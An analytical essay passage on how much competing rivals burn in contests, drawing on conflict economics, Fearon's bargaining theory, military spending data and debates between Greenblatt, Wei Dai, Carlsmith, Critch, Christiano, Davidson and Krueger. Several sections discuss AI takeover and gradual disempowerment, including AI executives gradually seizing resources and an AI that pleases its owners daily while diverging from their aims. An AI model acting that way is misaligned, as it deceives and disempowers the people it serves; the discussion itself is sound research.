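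These results don't always hold. Garfinkel and Skaperdas warn that the even split may disappear if the two sides' contributions to output combine in a more complicated way than addition. In *The paradox of power revisited*, Cruz and Torrens (2019) modeled a group whose members fight one another while the group also fights outsiders. They found that the paradox holds only for the internal conflict.

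The underlying theory has some laboratory support. *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) tested Hirshleifer's model in 24 experiments with 279 people. The players' choices were much closer to the self-interested equilibrium than to the cooperative solution that would have earned the group more. Economists have since cited the experiment as support for the paradox itself. But players who kept the same partner moved further towards cooperation than those whose partners changed. Governments and large companies mostly face the same rivals repeatedly, so the equilibrium may overstate how much they would burn.

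The paradox also affects Wei Dai's galaxies, where each player's starting resources are safe. Suppose one player owns 0.7 of galaxy 1 and the other owns 0.3, with r = 1. The formulas in *Contest Models of War* give these results for prizes of different sizes:

| Prize | Richer spends | Poorer spends | Richer's part of the prize | Richer's final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% | 63% |
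| 2 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 61% | 65% |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 70% | 70% |

When the prize is modest, both players spend the same amount and the poorer one catches up. The richer player could win a larger part by spending more, but the gain would be smaller than the extra spending. Shares stay proportional to resources only in the last row, where both players spend everything they have, and only because r is 1. If r were 2 in that row, the richer player would take 84% of the prize.

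The same reasoning applies to Christiano's example, in which humans hold 99% of resources and an unaligned AI holds 1%. Suppose they compete for a second galaxy in a contest with r = 1. If the humans act as one, the AI spends its entire 0.01 units and the humans' best reply is to spend 0.09, which leaves the AI with 10% of the new galaxy. The humans could hold the AI to 1% by spending all 0.99 of their units, but they would end with only 0.99 units. Spending 0.09 leaves them with 1.8. Their share of all remaining resources then falls from 99% to about 95%, and the two sides burn only 5% of the total.

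If the humans instead compete as 99 separate groups, each the size of the AI, then each of the 100 rivals spends 0.0099 of its 0.01. Every rival's share stays at exactly 1%, so the humans keep their 99%, as expected from the strategy-stealing argument. But together they have only about 1 unit left, a little over half of what they would have had by acting together. The contest has burned 49.5% of the two galaxies.

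## The case that the loss is small

Ryan Greenblatt expects rivals to burn only a small fraction of the long-run total, even if they never negotiate. In his exchange with Wei Dai, he doubted that burning more would win anyone a much larger part of the universe, because a tiny amount of resources could launch a vast number of probes at close to the highest possible speed. He said he might be totally wrong, and he hadn't looked into the question seriously because nothing else he believed seemed to depend on the answer.

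*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human work and thinking, even without a sudden takeover. Greenblatt replied in comments on the paper that ordinary selfishness should prevent this if AI does what its owners want. Shareholders and board members want to keep their power and will vote accordingly, so some humans should still hold most of it even if nobody coordinates. This reply is mostly about who will be in control, so it depends little on how much is wasted. Greenblatt said waste would undermine his argument only if it used up "a substantial fraction of all human resources" in the long run.

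If rivals burned a fifth of all resources, humans would still fully control the other four fifths, so Greenblatt's conclusion about control would still hold. But nobody could use the fifth that was burned. Since he can be right about control even if the loss is large, his belief that the loss is small needs separate support.

### What Greenblatt grants

Greenblatt finds it quite plausible that, even leaving misaligned AI aside, conflict will kill more than half of all people during the singularity, the period in which AI transforms technology extremely fast. He calls this obviously very bad, but denies that it would leave humanity as a whole without power.

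He also expects that, by default, fusion-powered industry would boil the oceans soon after very powerful AI arrives. Anyone who stayed out of that industry might fall far behind. He thinks rivals would probably coordinate to prevent this, and that people could survive even without coordination, for example as emulated minds running on computers. He guesses that boiling the oceans would speed up industrial growth by much less than a year, which is far too small a gain to justify the damage.

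These concessions are compatible with a small loss only because Greenblatt takes the viewpoint of longtermists, who care mainly about the far future. Like Christiano, he includes the distant stars in his total, so a war that ruined half of Earth would barely reduce it, even though the people killed would lose everything.

### How the burning could stay small

Greenblatt's remark about probes amounts to a claim that effort has quickly diminishing returns. In Wei Dai's galaxy model, where rivals burn a quarter of everything, more spending always wins a little more of the prize. Suppose instead that anything a player spends beyond 0.01 units has no effect, perhaps because its probes already travel at nearly the speed of light. Each player then spends 0.01 units. Together they burn 0.02 of the 2 units available, so the burned fraction in the accounting identity falls from 25% to 1%, while the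 shares stay even.

Some of the effort may also be worth making even without a rival. If each player would have sent 0.2 units' worth of ships just to settle the new galaxy, the contest still leads each to send 0.25, but only 0.05 of that is competitive spending, so the burned fraction is 5%. If settling the galaxy properly takes 0.25 units or more, the rivalry adds nothing to what they spend.

Neither example shows that real returns diminish this fast, and Wei Dai doubted that they would for extra ships.

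Protection can also become cheaper relative to the economy as it grows. Greenblatt argued that an aligned AI could keep its humans alive with a tiny fraction of the resources it gains for them, and put the current cost of feeding everyone at about 1% of world output. Another commenter objected that food is a low bar, and that letting everyone live as comfortably as today would take something like 100% of today's output. If the economy grew a hundredfold, that standard of living would cost 1% of the new total. But while the economy is near its present size, only Greenblatt's lower standard is cheap.

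Growth lowers the burned fraction only if the cost of protection doesn't grow with it. People need the same amount of food however rich their rival is, but they may have to stop more missiles if the rival is richer. Suppose two equally rich rivals can each put 20% of their budget into attack, and stopping a dollar's worth of attack costs ten cents. Each has to spend 2% of its budget on defence, whether that budget is a billion dollars or a trillion. If stopping a dollar's worth costs two dollars, each has to spend 40%. To keep the burned fraction small against a growing rival, a group needs a favourable offence-defence balance, meaning it can withstand an attack for much less than the attack cost to launch. Greenblatt thinks defence will probably have this advantage in space.

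He also expects many losses to happen only once. For example, he is optimistic that people could be safe from bioweapons within a year or two of having wildly superhuman AI. Whether a loss recurs makes a large difference while resources are growing. Suppose two rivals each start with 100 units that double every year. After ten years without burning, each has 102,400. If each loses 10% in one year only, it ends with 92,160. If each loses 10% every year, it ends with about 35,700. The rivals' shares are equal in all three cases, but the single loss burns 10% of what each would have had, while the yearly losses burn about 65%.

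Even the recurring loss matters less if there is a limit to how much anyone can gain. A group that doubles its resources every year takes about ten years to grow a thousandfold, or about twelve if it also loses 10% each year. If both groups reach the same limit and the losses stop, the burning has delayed the second group by about two years, which is trivial if the resources last for billions of years. But if rivals must keep burning resources to guard what they have won, the losses continue after the growth ends.

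Other contests change the share in the identity without changing the total. In Greenblatt's example, rivals compete over the size of their bribes. A bribe moves money from a company to an official, who can still spend it. He treats this as a one-time shift in power, which is right for the bribe but not for what people spend on arranging and hiding it.

### The same loss for people who want different things

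How much a group loses when half of everything burns depends on how its value rises with its resources.

Some people's wants are soon satisfied, so losing resources takes little value from them. Suppose a community values every doubling of its resources equally, and has doubled them 20 times from bare subsistence, making it about a million times richer. Losing half its resources would undo one of the 20 doublings, which is 5% of the value it has gained since subsistence. After 40 doublings, losing half would take away 2.5%.

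If the value a group gets is proportional to its resources, losing half the resources means losing half the value. This is true of someone who wants as many happy lives as possible, if each life takes the same amount of energy. It is also roughly true of Greenblatt's longtermists, who care mostly about long-run resources. Being rich doesn't reduce the fraction of value they lose, so their loss is small only if the burned fraction is small.

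Value can also rise faster than resources, as in Wei Dai's example of black holes. Computing produces entropy, roughly disorder, which a civilisation has to put somewhere. The amount of entropy a black hole can absorb grows with the square of its mass. If entropy disposal limits how much a civilisation can compute, one that loses half its mass loses three quarters of its computing capacity, and so three quarters of its value.

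| How value rises with resources | Value lost if 1% burns | If 25% burns | If 50% burns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal value for each doubling, after 20 doublings | 0.07% | 2% | 5% |
| In proportion | 1% | 25% | 50% |
| With the square | 2% | 44% | 75% |

These differences also affect how willing rivals are to fight. Suppose two rivals can divide everything evenly or fight a war that each has a 30% chance of winning outright, with a 40% chance that nothing survives. Half of everything gives the easily satisfied community 95% of the value of the whole, so it would prefer war only if its chance of winning were above 95%. A group whose value is proportional to resources would also choose the even division, which is worth 50% of the whole to it, while the war is worth 30%. But if value rises with the square of resources for both rivals, half is worth only 25% of the whole and both prefer the war,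 so the groups that lose most from burning can be the most willing to risk it.

Easily satisfied groups have little reason to compete for more than they need, which keeps their own spending low. They still have to defend what they need from rivals who are never satisfied. When both kinds of group are present, the amount they burn in total therefore depends heavily on how many resources the easily satisfied groups need to defend themselves.

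### Keeping up can cost control

The argument so far assumes that each group decides how to use whatever it has left. Kulveit and colleagues dispute that this will hold for humans. They expect competition to push decision-makers at every level to replace people with AI, and they expect anyone who refuses to lose their place to someone who agrees. A company or country could then keep its whole share, burn nothing, and still produce little of value to the people in it, because they would no longer decide what it does. Greenblatt took their paper to predict this even if everybody had an aligned AI representative, and a co-author confirmed that such representatives might not be enough.

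Kulveit pointed to the British tax authority, which still collects money in the king's name. In the 13th century, the king had a large say over customs revenue and could spend it, but today he has almost no say. Another commenter replied that kings didn't lose this power quietly, since Charles I was executed and revolutions curbed his successors. The reply weakens the example as evidence for a gradual and unnoticed loss, but an institution can clearly keep running after its nominal owner loses control of it.

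A defender of the paper put the problem to Greenblatt as a model. Two teams, A and B, each consist of humans and AI. The humans start in charge and decide whether to stay in charge for the next week. Team A's humans tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B's humans ask for the same thing, but only if they are sure to stay in charge. Only the more powerful team survives the week. The defender predicted that team A would survive, but that its humans would no longer be in power.

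Greenblatt asked why only one team could survive, and whether B would keep losing power or lose some of it once. In his revised model, two AI companies start level on average, with B anywhere from three months ahead to three months behind. Company A wants AI systems descended from its own to have power. Company B wants its humans to control as many resources as possible on average.

Greenblatt argued that if people have solved alignment, B's AI can seek power in exactly the same way as A's. It only has to let its humans decide what the resources are for in the long run, and use a small amount of them to keep those humans alive. B then loses almost no power, and has nearly a 50% chance of winning even if there can be only one winner.

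If alignment is still unsolved, Greenblatt supposed that B delays by a month to work on safety, which gives it a 50% chance of aligning its AI. B then wins the race only if it began more than a month ahead, which covers two of the six months in the range. Its chance of winning with an aligned AI is therefore 1/3 × 1/2, or one in six. Greenblatt calls this a one-time cost, but it cuts the chance that B's humans end up in control by two thirds.

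Greenblatt thought the real disagreement was over whether this loss recurs. His critic imagined an AI that truthfully offers its owners a successor with only a 90% chance of being aligned, but which will make them win if it is aligned. The owners might well accept. If people accept similar odds for ten generations of AI, the chance that every generation is aligned falls to about 35%. Greenblatt hoped that an early success would produce AI systems that work to align their successors and preserve human power, so the risk would shrink with each generation.

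The critic also expected good evidence of alignment to keep requiring enormous resources, even for AI that is aligned. This matters because team B's humans had asked to be *sure* of staying in charge, while Greenblatt's company B wanted only as much control as possible on average. An aligned AI can defer to its humans with almost no loss, but proving that it will could take time that a less careful rival doesn't spend. Greenblatt's reply succeeds if people can trust their AI without repeating resource-intensive checks. If they can't, the two-team model becomes more worrying.

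A cheaper AI workforce wouldn't by itself determine whether the loss is large. One commenter argued that investors would prefer a company that spends $10,000 a month on ten AI workers to one that spends $5,000 on a human and $5,000 on five AI workers. Greenblatt agreed that humans might all lose their jobs quickly, but noted that a company without human employees can still have human owners. He didn't think the typical person should find that reassuring.

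Tom Davidson makes a similar case in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that competition gives owners a reason to let AI run their businesses without supervision, but no reason to give the AI the profits. At worst, people could wait in a bunker or as brain scans while their AI delegates fought a ferocious economic or military contest, and then take control of what the delegates had won. He guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power despite aligned AI are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. Waiting out the contest would protect people's control over their share, but the delegates could still burn most of the total.

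Davidson also tried to make the strongest opposing case, and found it more convincing than he expected. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies and several blocs of countries compete, and AI that partly pursues its own aims is more profitable to use. Each person who uses it gains relative to other people, while humanity as a whole controls less and less. People adopt beliefs that justify their actions and prefer AI that plays down the danger. Individuals can therefore keep or even raise their shares of human wealth while humanity's share of total wealth shrinks, even if no one destroys anything.

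David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks something like this has begun. In a comment on Davidson's post, he imagined people accepting a deal that makes them rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI takes over and does as it pleases. The more people accept, the harder it becomes for others to refuse, because they need power now to have any later. He added that "the AI arms race is burning the commons every day", and didn't expect it to stop. Davidson objected that an owner with a truly aligned AI could hand over control to a system that kept representing the owner's interests. Krueger answered that people might still choose short-term gain, but his main worry was the technical problem that making AI safe may reduce performance so much that competitors leave known safety methods unused.

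Krueger gave no figure for how much is burning, and the deals he describes use up future control more than present resources. In the identity, that loss of control lowers the probability that the total survives for humans. If racing raises the chance that humans lose control of everything from zero to 10%, they lose a tenth of their expected value, even if the rivals burn no resources.

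## The case that rivals can agree to stop

If two rivals each spend 40 units when 10 would do, an agreement to cut back would save them 60 units between them. Carlsmith is optimistic about ending much negative-sum competition because nobody wants the waste itself and everyone gains by stopping it. Rivals can stop if they foresee the loss and make commitments that the others believe. He admits that this is hard in practice, but hopes that better technology will make it much easier. He worries more about rivals whose values give them an advantage that no agreement would remove.

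Rivals have always had this much to gain from agreements, but have often failed to make them. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why, using the example of two states dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each state, and both prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than $30.

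Suppose states A and B are contesting a prize worth 1. A would win a war with probability p, and in fighting it A would lose c_A and B would lose c_B. A prefers any share above p − c_A to war, and B prefers peace whenever A's share is below p + c_B. The distance between those limits is c_A + c_B, the total value the war would destroy, so a more destructive war leaves a wider range of agreements that both states prefer to fighting.

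This result requires that the states can divide the prize and that their leaders don't like gambling with it. Groups whose value rises with the square of their resources don't meet the second condition.

States that avoid a war still lose what they spend on arms. To save that money, they have to agree to limit their arms, and each has to trust that the other is keeping to the limit.

### Hidden strength

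Two states can't reach a deal if both are sure of winning. Each would value war at $80, and no division of $100 gives both $80. Fearon argues that fully rational leaders with the same information would agree on the odds, so if they disagree, at least one must know something the other doesn't.

In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff expected an even chance of winning if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe anything Japan said about the quality of its army, and revealing the plan of attack would have made it less likely to work. Russia refused to make real compromises, and Japan went to war.

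States also hide how much a war would hurt them. Suppose A doesn't know whether a war would cost B $10 or $30. B will accept as little as $40 in the first case and $20 in the second. A can safely demand $60, or it can demand $80 and risk a war worth $30 to it. If A thinks there is a 70% chance that B's cost is $30, demanding $80 is worth $65 on average, so A does so despite the 30% chance of war. B can't prevent this by telling A its cost, because it would claim a cost of $10 either way.

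Hidden military strength may matter less than this theory suggests. If it were a common cause of war, leaders would lower their estimate of their chances of winning when an opponent stood firm in a crisis. Fearon knew of no clear case of this, though leaders often changed their minds about an opponent's willingness to fight. Some disagreements about strength may come from poor reasoning, which better information wouldn't necessarily fix.

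AI adds capabilities that are hard to see from outside. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that satellites can help a government estimate the size of a rival's data centres but can't reveal which algorithms run in them. The problem grows if developers keep their best models to themselves for longer. Spies can help, and more openness usually does too, but a government that learns how far ahead its rival is might become more willing to attack.

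Technology might also let rivals reveal only what an agreement requires. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing anything else. A country might one day use something similar to prove that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, without giving away how. Reliable lie detectors could let leaders prove their intentions. But technology could also make deception more effective, and Assadi thinks nobody should be very confident about which effect will be stronger.

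Imperfect verification can still be worth having. In Wei Dai's two-galaxy model, each player spends 0.25 of a galaxy on the contest and ends with 0.75. Suppose they agree to spend 0.05 each, which would leave each with 0.95. If nobody checks, a cheater does best by spending about 0.17. The cheater then ends with 1.10 and the honest player with 0.67, less than the 0.75 the honest player would have had without an agreement. If inspectors catch any spending above 0.07, a cheater can get at most 1.01 without being caught, and the honest player still gets 0.87. The honest player does better than with no agreement as long as the cheater spends less than about 0.117, over twice the agreed limit. Even if both players cheat up to 0.07, they burn 7% of the two galaxies instead of 25%.

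This tolerance disappears if even the slightest lead wins the whole second galaxy. The honest player then ends with only 0.45, no matter how little the other side hides.

### When power is about to shift

Rivals who agree about their present strength may still be unable to trust each other if one of them is about to become stronger. Suppose two countries have 100 units to divide every year for ten years. A war would use up 100 units from each country, and the winner would take all 100 units that year and every year after. This year each country has an even chance of winning, but from next year country A would have a 90% chance.

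If B fights now, it can expect 400 units, which is half of 1,000, minus the 100 units lost by fighting. If it waits, it can expect to lose 10 units by fighting next year (10% of 900, minus 100), so it will have to accept whatever A offers. A can give B this year's 100 units but can't credibly promise to share the other 900. B therefore attacks, although an even split for all ten years would have given each country 500 units instead of 400.

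Fearon stresses that in this situation the declining country fears the peace it will have to accept later, and not necessarily an attack by its rival. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing strength in this way. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk a war, but not that it caused the war by itself.

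A concession can itself cause the shift in power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands that Stalin apparently considered necessary for defending Leningrad. One of the main reasons was that the Finns expected him to use the islands to press for more. The two countries then went to war. A rival that disarms first, or hands over a technology as part of a deal, takes a similar risk.

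A large advantage from striking first can also ruin an agreement. In the $100 example, suppose each state would win 65% of the time if it attacked first and 35% if it waited. Each needs at least $45 to prefer peace to a surprise attack, so an even split still works. If the odds are 75% and 25%, each needs $55, and together they need more than the $100 available. They would still prefer an even split to war, but neither could trust the other to keep to it. Fearon doubts that the advantage has often been this large, but a smaller one still leaves fewer deals that would hold.

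Advanced AI could produce an unusually large shift in power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* estimates that a country which builds superintelligence on its own is more than 50% likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that other countries can't meaningfully constrain the leader. That country could then break any earlier treaty without fearing punishment. Its rivals might attack before it gains that lead, even if they would be content with a share of the wealth superintelligence could create, because they couldn't be sure of receiving it.

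One remedy is to make it expensive to break a promise. Assadi describes a proposal that countries signing an environmental treaty should first deposit large sums, which they lose if they don't comply, and suggests that peace treaties could work the same way. In the ten-year example, A would gain 450 units by taking everything after the first year instead of keeping to an even split, so its deposit would have to exceed 450. Somebody A couldn't overpower would also have to hold the deposit, because a country with a decisive advantage could take it back.

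Rivals might instead build their own enforcer. Assadi discusses "treaty bots", robots that both sides would design together to enforce an agreement without further orders. But one side might sabotage the design. A 2015 programming contest, held with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, asked entrants to write warhead-inspection software that looked honest but secretly gave false results. The winning program could identify an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could have claimed credit for dismantling weapons it still had. AI systems built from neural networks may be even harder to inspect than ordinary software because reading their code reveals little about what they will do.

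*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* also suggests training a country's AI to refuse to help that country overpower others. Other countries would then have to check how the AI was trained and whether its developers had a second AI without that restriction. The agreement would again depend on information that the leading country could hide.

A rising state sometimes has the simpler option of giving away part of what makes it stronger. European states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains, and Fearon interprets this as a way to avoid preventive war. A country leading in AI could similarly share its models or computing power. It would give up some of its lead, but that may be better than fighting a war over it.

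### Dividing the savings

Rivals who can verify an agreement and trust each other to keep it still have to decide how to divide the savings. In the earlier model of arms and production, one side started with 140 units and the other with 60. Together they spent 100 units on arms, and each ended with 50. If they disarmed, they would have 200 units to divide, and any division that gave each side more than 50 would leave both better off.

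The richer side could propose that each keep what it started with, 140 and 60. The poorer side could reply that they would be equally strong in a conflict, so each should get 100. Either split would leave both sides better off than arming, but each side has a reason to hold out for the one it prefers. If they have to arm while they negotiate, a long dispute can use up much of what they are arguing about.

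Some prizes are also hard to divide, such as a throne or a holy site. Fearon finds this a less convincing cause of war than hidden information or broken promises, because rivals can usually add money to a deal, trade one issue for another, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts and avoid a war between families. Assadi describes a system that fishers in Alanya, Turkey, enforced themselves in the 1970s. They divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved over by one spot each day.

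Customs and domestic politics often rule out solutions like these. For example, when France and Prussia quarrelled over who should be king of Spain, nobody seems to have proposed that the candidates take turns. AI negotiators could find complicated trades that people would miss, but they couldn't make the public accept those trades.

Greater wealth could make such disputes less bitter if people's wants are easily satisfied, but Assadi notes that future decision-makers may be harder to satisfy.

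### An agreement that burns nothing

Greenblatt expected negotiation over space to be particularly easy, because he thought few parties would have strongly locust-like values. Wei Dai replied that even easy negotiation wouldn't protect everyone's share. In his button game, A surrenders and takes 2 points because pressing the button, which might destroy the prize, is worth only 1.8.

Nothing burns, and no other result would be better for both players. But if nobody had a button, a coin toss would decide the winner, giving A 2.5 points on average and B 1.5. With the button, A loses half a point and any chance of winning, while B's score doubles to 3.

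A gives in only because it values B's victory at more than the 1.8 points it could get by pressing. If B's victory were worth 1.5 to A, A would press, and there would be a 40% chance that everyone lost everything. B can therefore take the prize more easily when A cares more about saving it.

Better means of commitment could help A, but through a threat that it wouldn't otherwise want to carry out. Suppose A can bind itself to press the button unless B binds itself to a coin toss. B would get nothing if A pressed, so it would accept the toss, and A would get back its even chance. B could prevent this by first binding itself to refuse every such offer, after which A would do best to surrender. If each binds itself before hearing from the other, A has to press and may destroy the prize.

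Carlsmith hopes that rivals will become better at making commitments, but this is less reassuring if they can use the same technology to make threats. Rivals would need to agree on which commitments they may make before anyone gains an advantage by committing first.

### Would aligned AIs bargain better?

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, and Paul Christiano disagreed about how much AI would change these problems. Critch had imagined an economy in which automated companies trade mostly with one another and gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need. In his scenario, company boards tell their AI chief executives to consult them less often, because consultation makes the companies slower than their competitors. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement.

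Christiano thought this was mainly a failure of alignment. In his view, an AI that keeps its owners satisfied from day to day while moving further from what they want is a central example of misalignment. An aligned chief executive would explain the danger to the board and look for a way out. He accepted that alignment doesn't guarantee successful bargaining, but expected reasonably aligned AI systems to coordinate much as humans do. He therefore thought that improving coordination among existing people and institutions was generally more useful than technical research on how AI systems interact.

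Critch thought that coordination among AI systems was different, or at least connected to extinction risk in a distinctive way. He agreed with parts of Christiano's answer but thought it undervalued technical work. He cited smart contracts, agreements that software carries out automatically, as a technical idea that had already changed how people cooperate.

They disagreed most sharply over whether AI systems that pursue production would cooperate with each other better than the people they serve. Critch thought they might, since they would share a simple goal. Christiano asked why an American company would give its manufacturing secrets to a Chinese competitor when another American company could sell them and do better. Critch replied that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both benefited. But companies that still served their owners could make the same deal, so his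 reply doesn't explain why systems that pursue production would have an advantage.

Another participant argued that aligned AI could solve much of the problem by designing more cooperative successors. Even an uncooperative AI would have a reason to make itself more cooperative if there were some chance that others would do the same. A different participant thought that a few powerful governments could negotiate a slowdown, because their AI advisers would warn them that continuing could kill everyone, including them. Critch still put the chance of cultures racing each other to human extinction this century at 10% or more.

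Aligned AI could also be bad at bargaining. One participant imagined governments handing military decisions to systems that seem trustworthy because they perform well at most tasks. The systems honestly recommend commitments to retaliate automatically, and a war begins and moves too fast for people to stop. The reply was that an AI this powerful should be able to predict the danger and warn its government. The warning would help only if the government asked for the forecast before giving up control, and believed it.

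Christiano's case is stronger for a world that already has capable, aligned AI than for the years before it. In those years, people will still make most of the important decisions, including whether to slow AI development, without the AI advisers that might later make agreement easy.

### Rivals who want the burning

All of these agreements depend on rivals preferring not to burn resources, but Carlsmith's locusts value the burning itself. A paperclip maximizer would agree to stop wasting material it could turn into paperclips. A locust has no such reason to stop, and it may also enjoy building weapons. Carlsmith compares cooperating with a locust to cooperating with a leopard.

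Fearon made the same exception for states that enjoy fighting for its own sake. In his $100 example, if B enjoys war enough that the fighting itself is worth $30 to it after costs, B values war at $80. A still values war at $30, so no division of the $100 satisfies both. If the fighting is worth only $10 to B after costs, B values war at $60, which leaves $10 for a bargain. A mild locust might therefore accept payment to stop, although it might later burn the payment.

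Real rivals are more likely to be partly locust-like than completely so. When a questioner raised this, Carlsmith replied that competition could still push groups towards valuing growth for its own sake. He also conceded that he had made his argument a little too easy by choosing the most troublesome possible values, which competition might never produce. If that push is slow, the best time to make an agreement is while most rivals still want something other than growth.

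Carlsmith gives other reasons why a group with good values may be unable to copy a rival. Two of them, human fragility and persuasion, are also on Christiano's list. The rest are:

- A rival may lie, cheat or steal when the group's moral rules forbid it.
- The most competitive methods may involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, which the group wants to prevent.
- A rival that doesn't mind its successors having different values saves the effort of preventing this.
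- A rival that acts without much thought may gain ground, even if it makes mistakes by its own standards.

Most of these threaten the group's share but not necessarily the total. Unlike with locust-like values, an agreement may still be possible. A rival that exploits workers only because it is profitable would stop if offered enough in return. But the group has to provide that compensation, so it may still lose part of its share.

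### Stopping competition from above

If bargaining fails, Carlsmith considers preventing the competition by force. An authority could forbid anyone to create agents with locust-like values, or limit military power, reproduction, technological progress and expansion into space. He calls these measures scary and compares them to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

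Such an authority may not turn out as its supporters intended. It could become totalitarian or just incompetent, and it could protect itself from new ideas as guilds and monopolies do. A world without competition might also stop experimenting and learning. Even a well-meaning authority would need great foresight to prevent internal conflicts and keep its values from drifting while still letting them improve.

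The alternative may also be less bleak than the word "locust" implies. Carlsmith notes that a locust civilisation would need to be highly intelligent to build spaceships and solve new problems, and that it might be conscious if consciousness comes with that kind of intelligence. He still thinks that unrestrained competition could be very bad and that the best futures would require a good deal of constraint, at least on locust-like values.

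Assadi lists three things that could stop competition from taking the world in a direction almost nobody would choose: a world government, strong agreements between independent powers, and a strong advantage for defenders. With that advantage, a group could ignore its more aggressive neighbours.

How much control is worth accepting therefore depends partly on how well groups could defend themselves without it. One commenter on the video and transcript of the talk thought defenders had about an 80% chance of having the advantage in space, and that leaving locusts unchecked would therefore lose about 20% of the future's value on average. On that estimate, a world government that stopped every locust would still do more harm than good if it had more than a 20% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny that destroyed everything worth having.

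## How much existing rivalries consume

Armies, lobbyists and advertisers have long competed, and records of their spending provide a rough check on Wei Dai's galaxy model, in which two equal rivals spend half the value of the prize, and on Greenblatt's guess that rivals will burn much less. In most cases the spending is fairly well known but the value of the prize isn't. For example, a government publishes its defence budget but has no figure for what it would lose without an army.

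### Armies in peace and war

The simplest estimate of what military rivalry consumes is the share of output that countries spend on their armed forces. That share was 2.5% worldwide in 2025, but SIPRI's figures for individual countries vary widely.

| Military spending as a share of output | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| China | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| United States | 3.4% | 3.1% |
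| Poland | 1.9% | 4.5% |
| Russia | 5.4% | 7.5% |
| Israel | 5.2% | 7.8% |
| Ukraine | 3.7% | 40% |
| World | 2.2% | 2.5% |

These shares include some spending that doesn't offset a rival's, such as the cost of sending soldiers to help after a flood. They exclude everything war destroys, which must be a large part of Ukraine's loss.

World military spending rose by 41% after inflation between 2016 and 2025, and its share of world output rose slightly. China's military spending rose by 62% but stayed at 1.7% of its output, so it grew about as fast as the economy. This is evidence against the hope that protection will take a shrinking share of output as economies grow.

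Spending falls when a rival disappears. Conversable Economist's *Snapshots of Global Defense Spending* (2026) points to the drop in SIPRI's inflation-adjusted series after the Soviet Union collapsed. This is what we would expect if a good part of the earlier spending by the Soviet Union and its rivals had only offset the other side's.

Among the rivalries in the current figures, the war in Ukraine comes closest to total war. Russia spent an estimated $190 billion on its military in 2025 and Ukraine $84 billion. Dividing each country's military spending by the share of its output that spending represents implies that Russia's economy is about 12 times as large as Ukraine's, yet Russia outspends Ukraine by only 2.3 to one. This pattern fits Hirshleifer's paradox of power, in which the poorer side puts a much larger share of its resources into the fight. Together the two countries spend about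 10% of their combined output on their militaries.

The comparison is rough because some of Russia's budget has nothing to do with Ukraine, and Ukraine's figure leaves out financial military aid, which SIPRI counts in the donor's budget. The US alone had paid out $65 billion of its special funding for Ukraine-related support by the end of 2025.

In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model, two equal sides compete for everything they produce, and each puts r/(r + 1) of its resources into arms, where r is the decisiveness of the contest. With r = 1, that is half. To match the 2.5% figure, r would have to be about 0.026, and a country that doubled its arms would then raise its share of the prize from 50% to only 50.4%, which seems implausibly small. It is more plausible that most output isn't contested in an ordinary year. If the world consisted of two equal blocs contesting only 5% of its output, with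 r = 1, they would spend 2.5% of output on arms.

Ukraine's 40% fits this reading. Once an invasion puts the whole country at stake, spending gets much closer to the half that equal rivals would spend in the model, although Ukraine and Russia are far from equal.

Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, offers an explanation for why peaceful countries can't agree to spend even less on arms when so little is contested in peacetime. In his model, two states repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms deter attacks, can take territory, and give a state more say in other disputes. The states can cooperate by limiting their arms, but only up to a point, which Fearon calls the war constraint. If they cut arms further, one of them would rather attack than live with the arrangement.

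Fearon finds that arming to deter a neighbour makes peace less valuable to the state that pays for the arms, which makes war relatively more attractive to it. This cause of arms races differs from the usual explanation, which is uncertainty. In that explanation, known as the security dilemma, two states are content with their borders, but neither can be sure that the other is.

Suppose a country has 100 units a year and could expect the equivalent of 75 from going to war, partly because a victory would end its need to arm. If it spends 10 units on deterrence, peace is worth 90 and it has no reason to attack. If it spends 30, peace is worth only 70 and war looks better. Its neighbour must then arm more heavily to make an attack less promising, which makes peace less valuable to the neighbour too.

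If Fearon is right, states would keep spending on arms even if they knew each other's intentions perfectly. Some of the 2.5% is also unavoidable, because two states that cut their arms too far would break the war constraint. His model explains why this minimum exists but doesn't estimate its size.

### Why American politics is so cheap

Gordon Tullock, whose work on rent-seeking gave economists the standard contest formula, noticed in 1972 that American politics didn't seem to fit it. Campaigns cost about $200 million that year, though contributions could supposedly buy influence over hundreds of billions of dollars in public spending and regulatory costs.

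Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, found the same puzzle three decades later. Candidates and parties raised nearly $3 billion for the 2000 elections, about 0.15% of the $2 trillion the federal government spent that year. Two equal rivals competing for that budget with r = 1 would together have spent $1 trillion.

The gap is even larger for some industries. Defence contractors and their employees gave $13.2 million in 2000, when the government bought $134 billion of defence equipment and services. Crop producers and processors gave $3.3 million and received $22.1 billion in loans and price supports.

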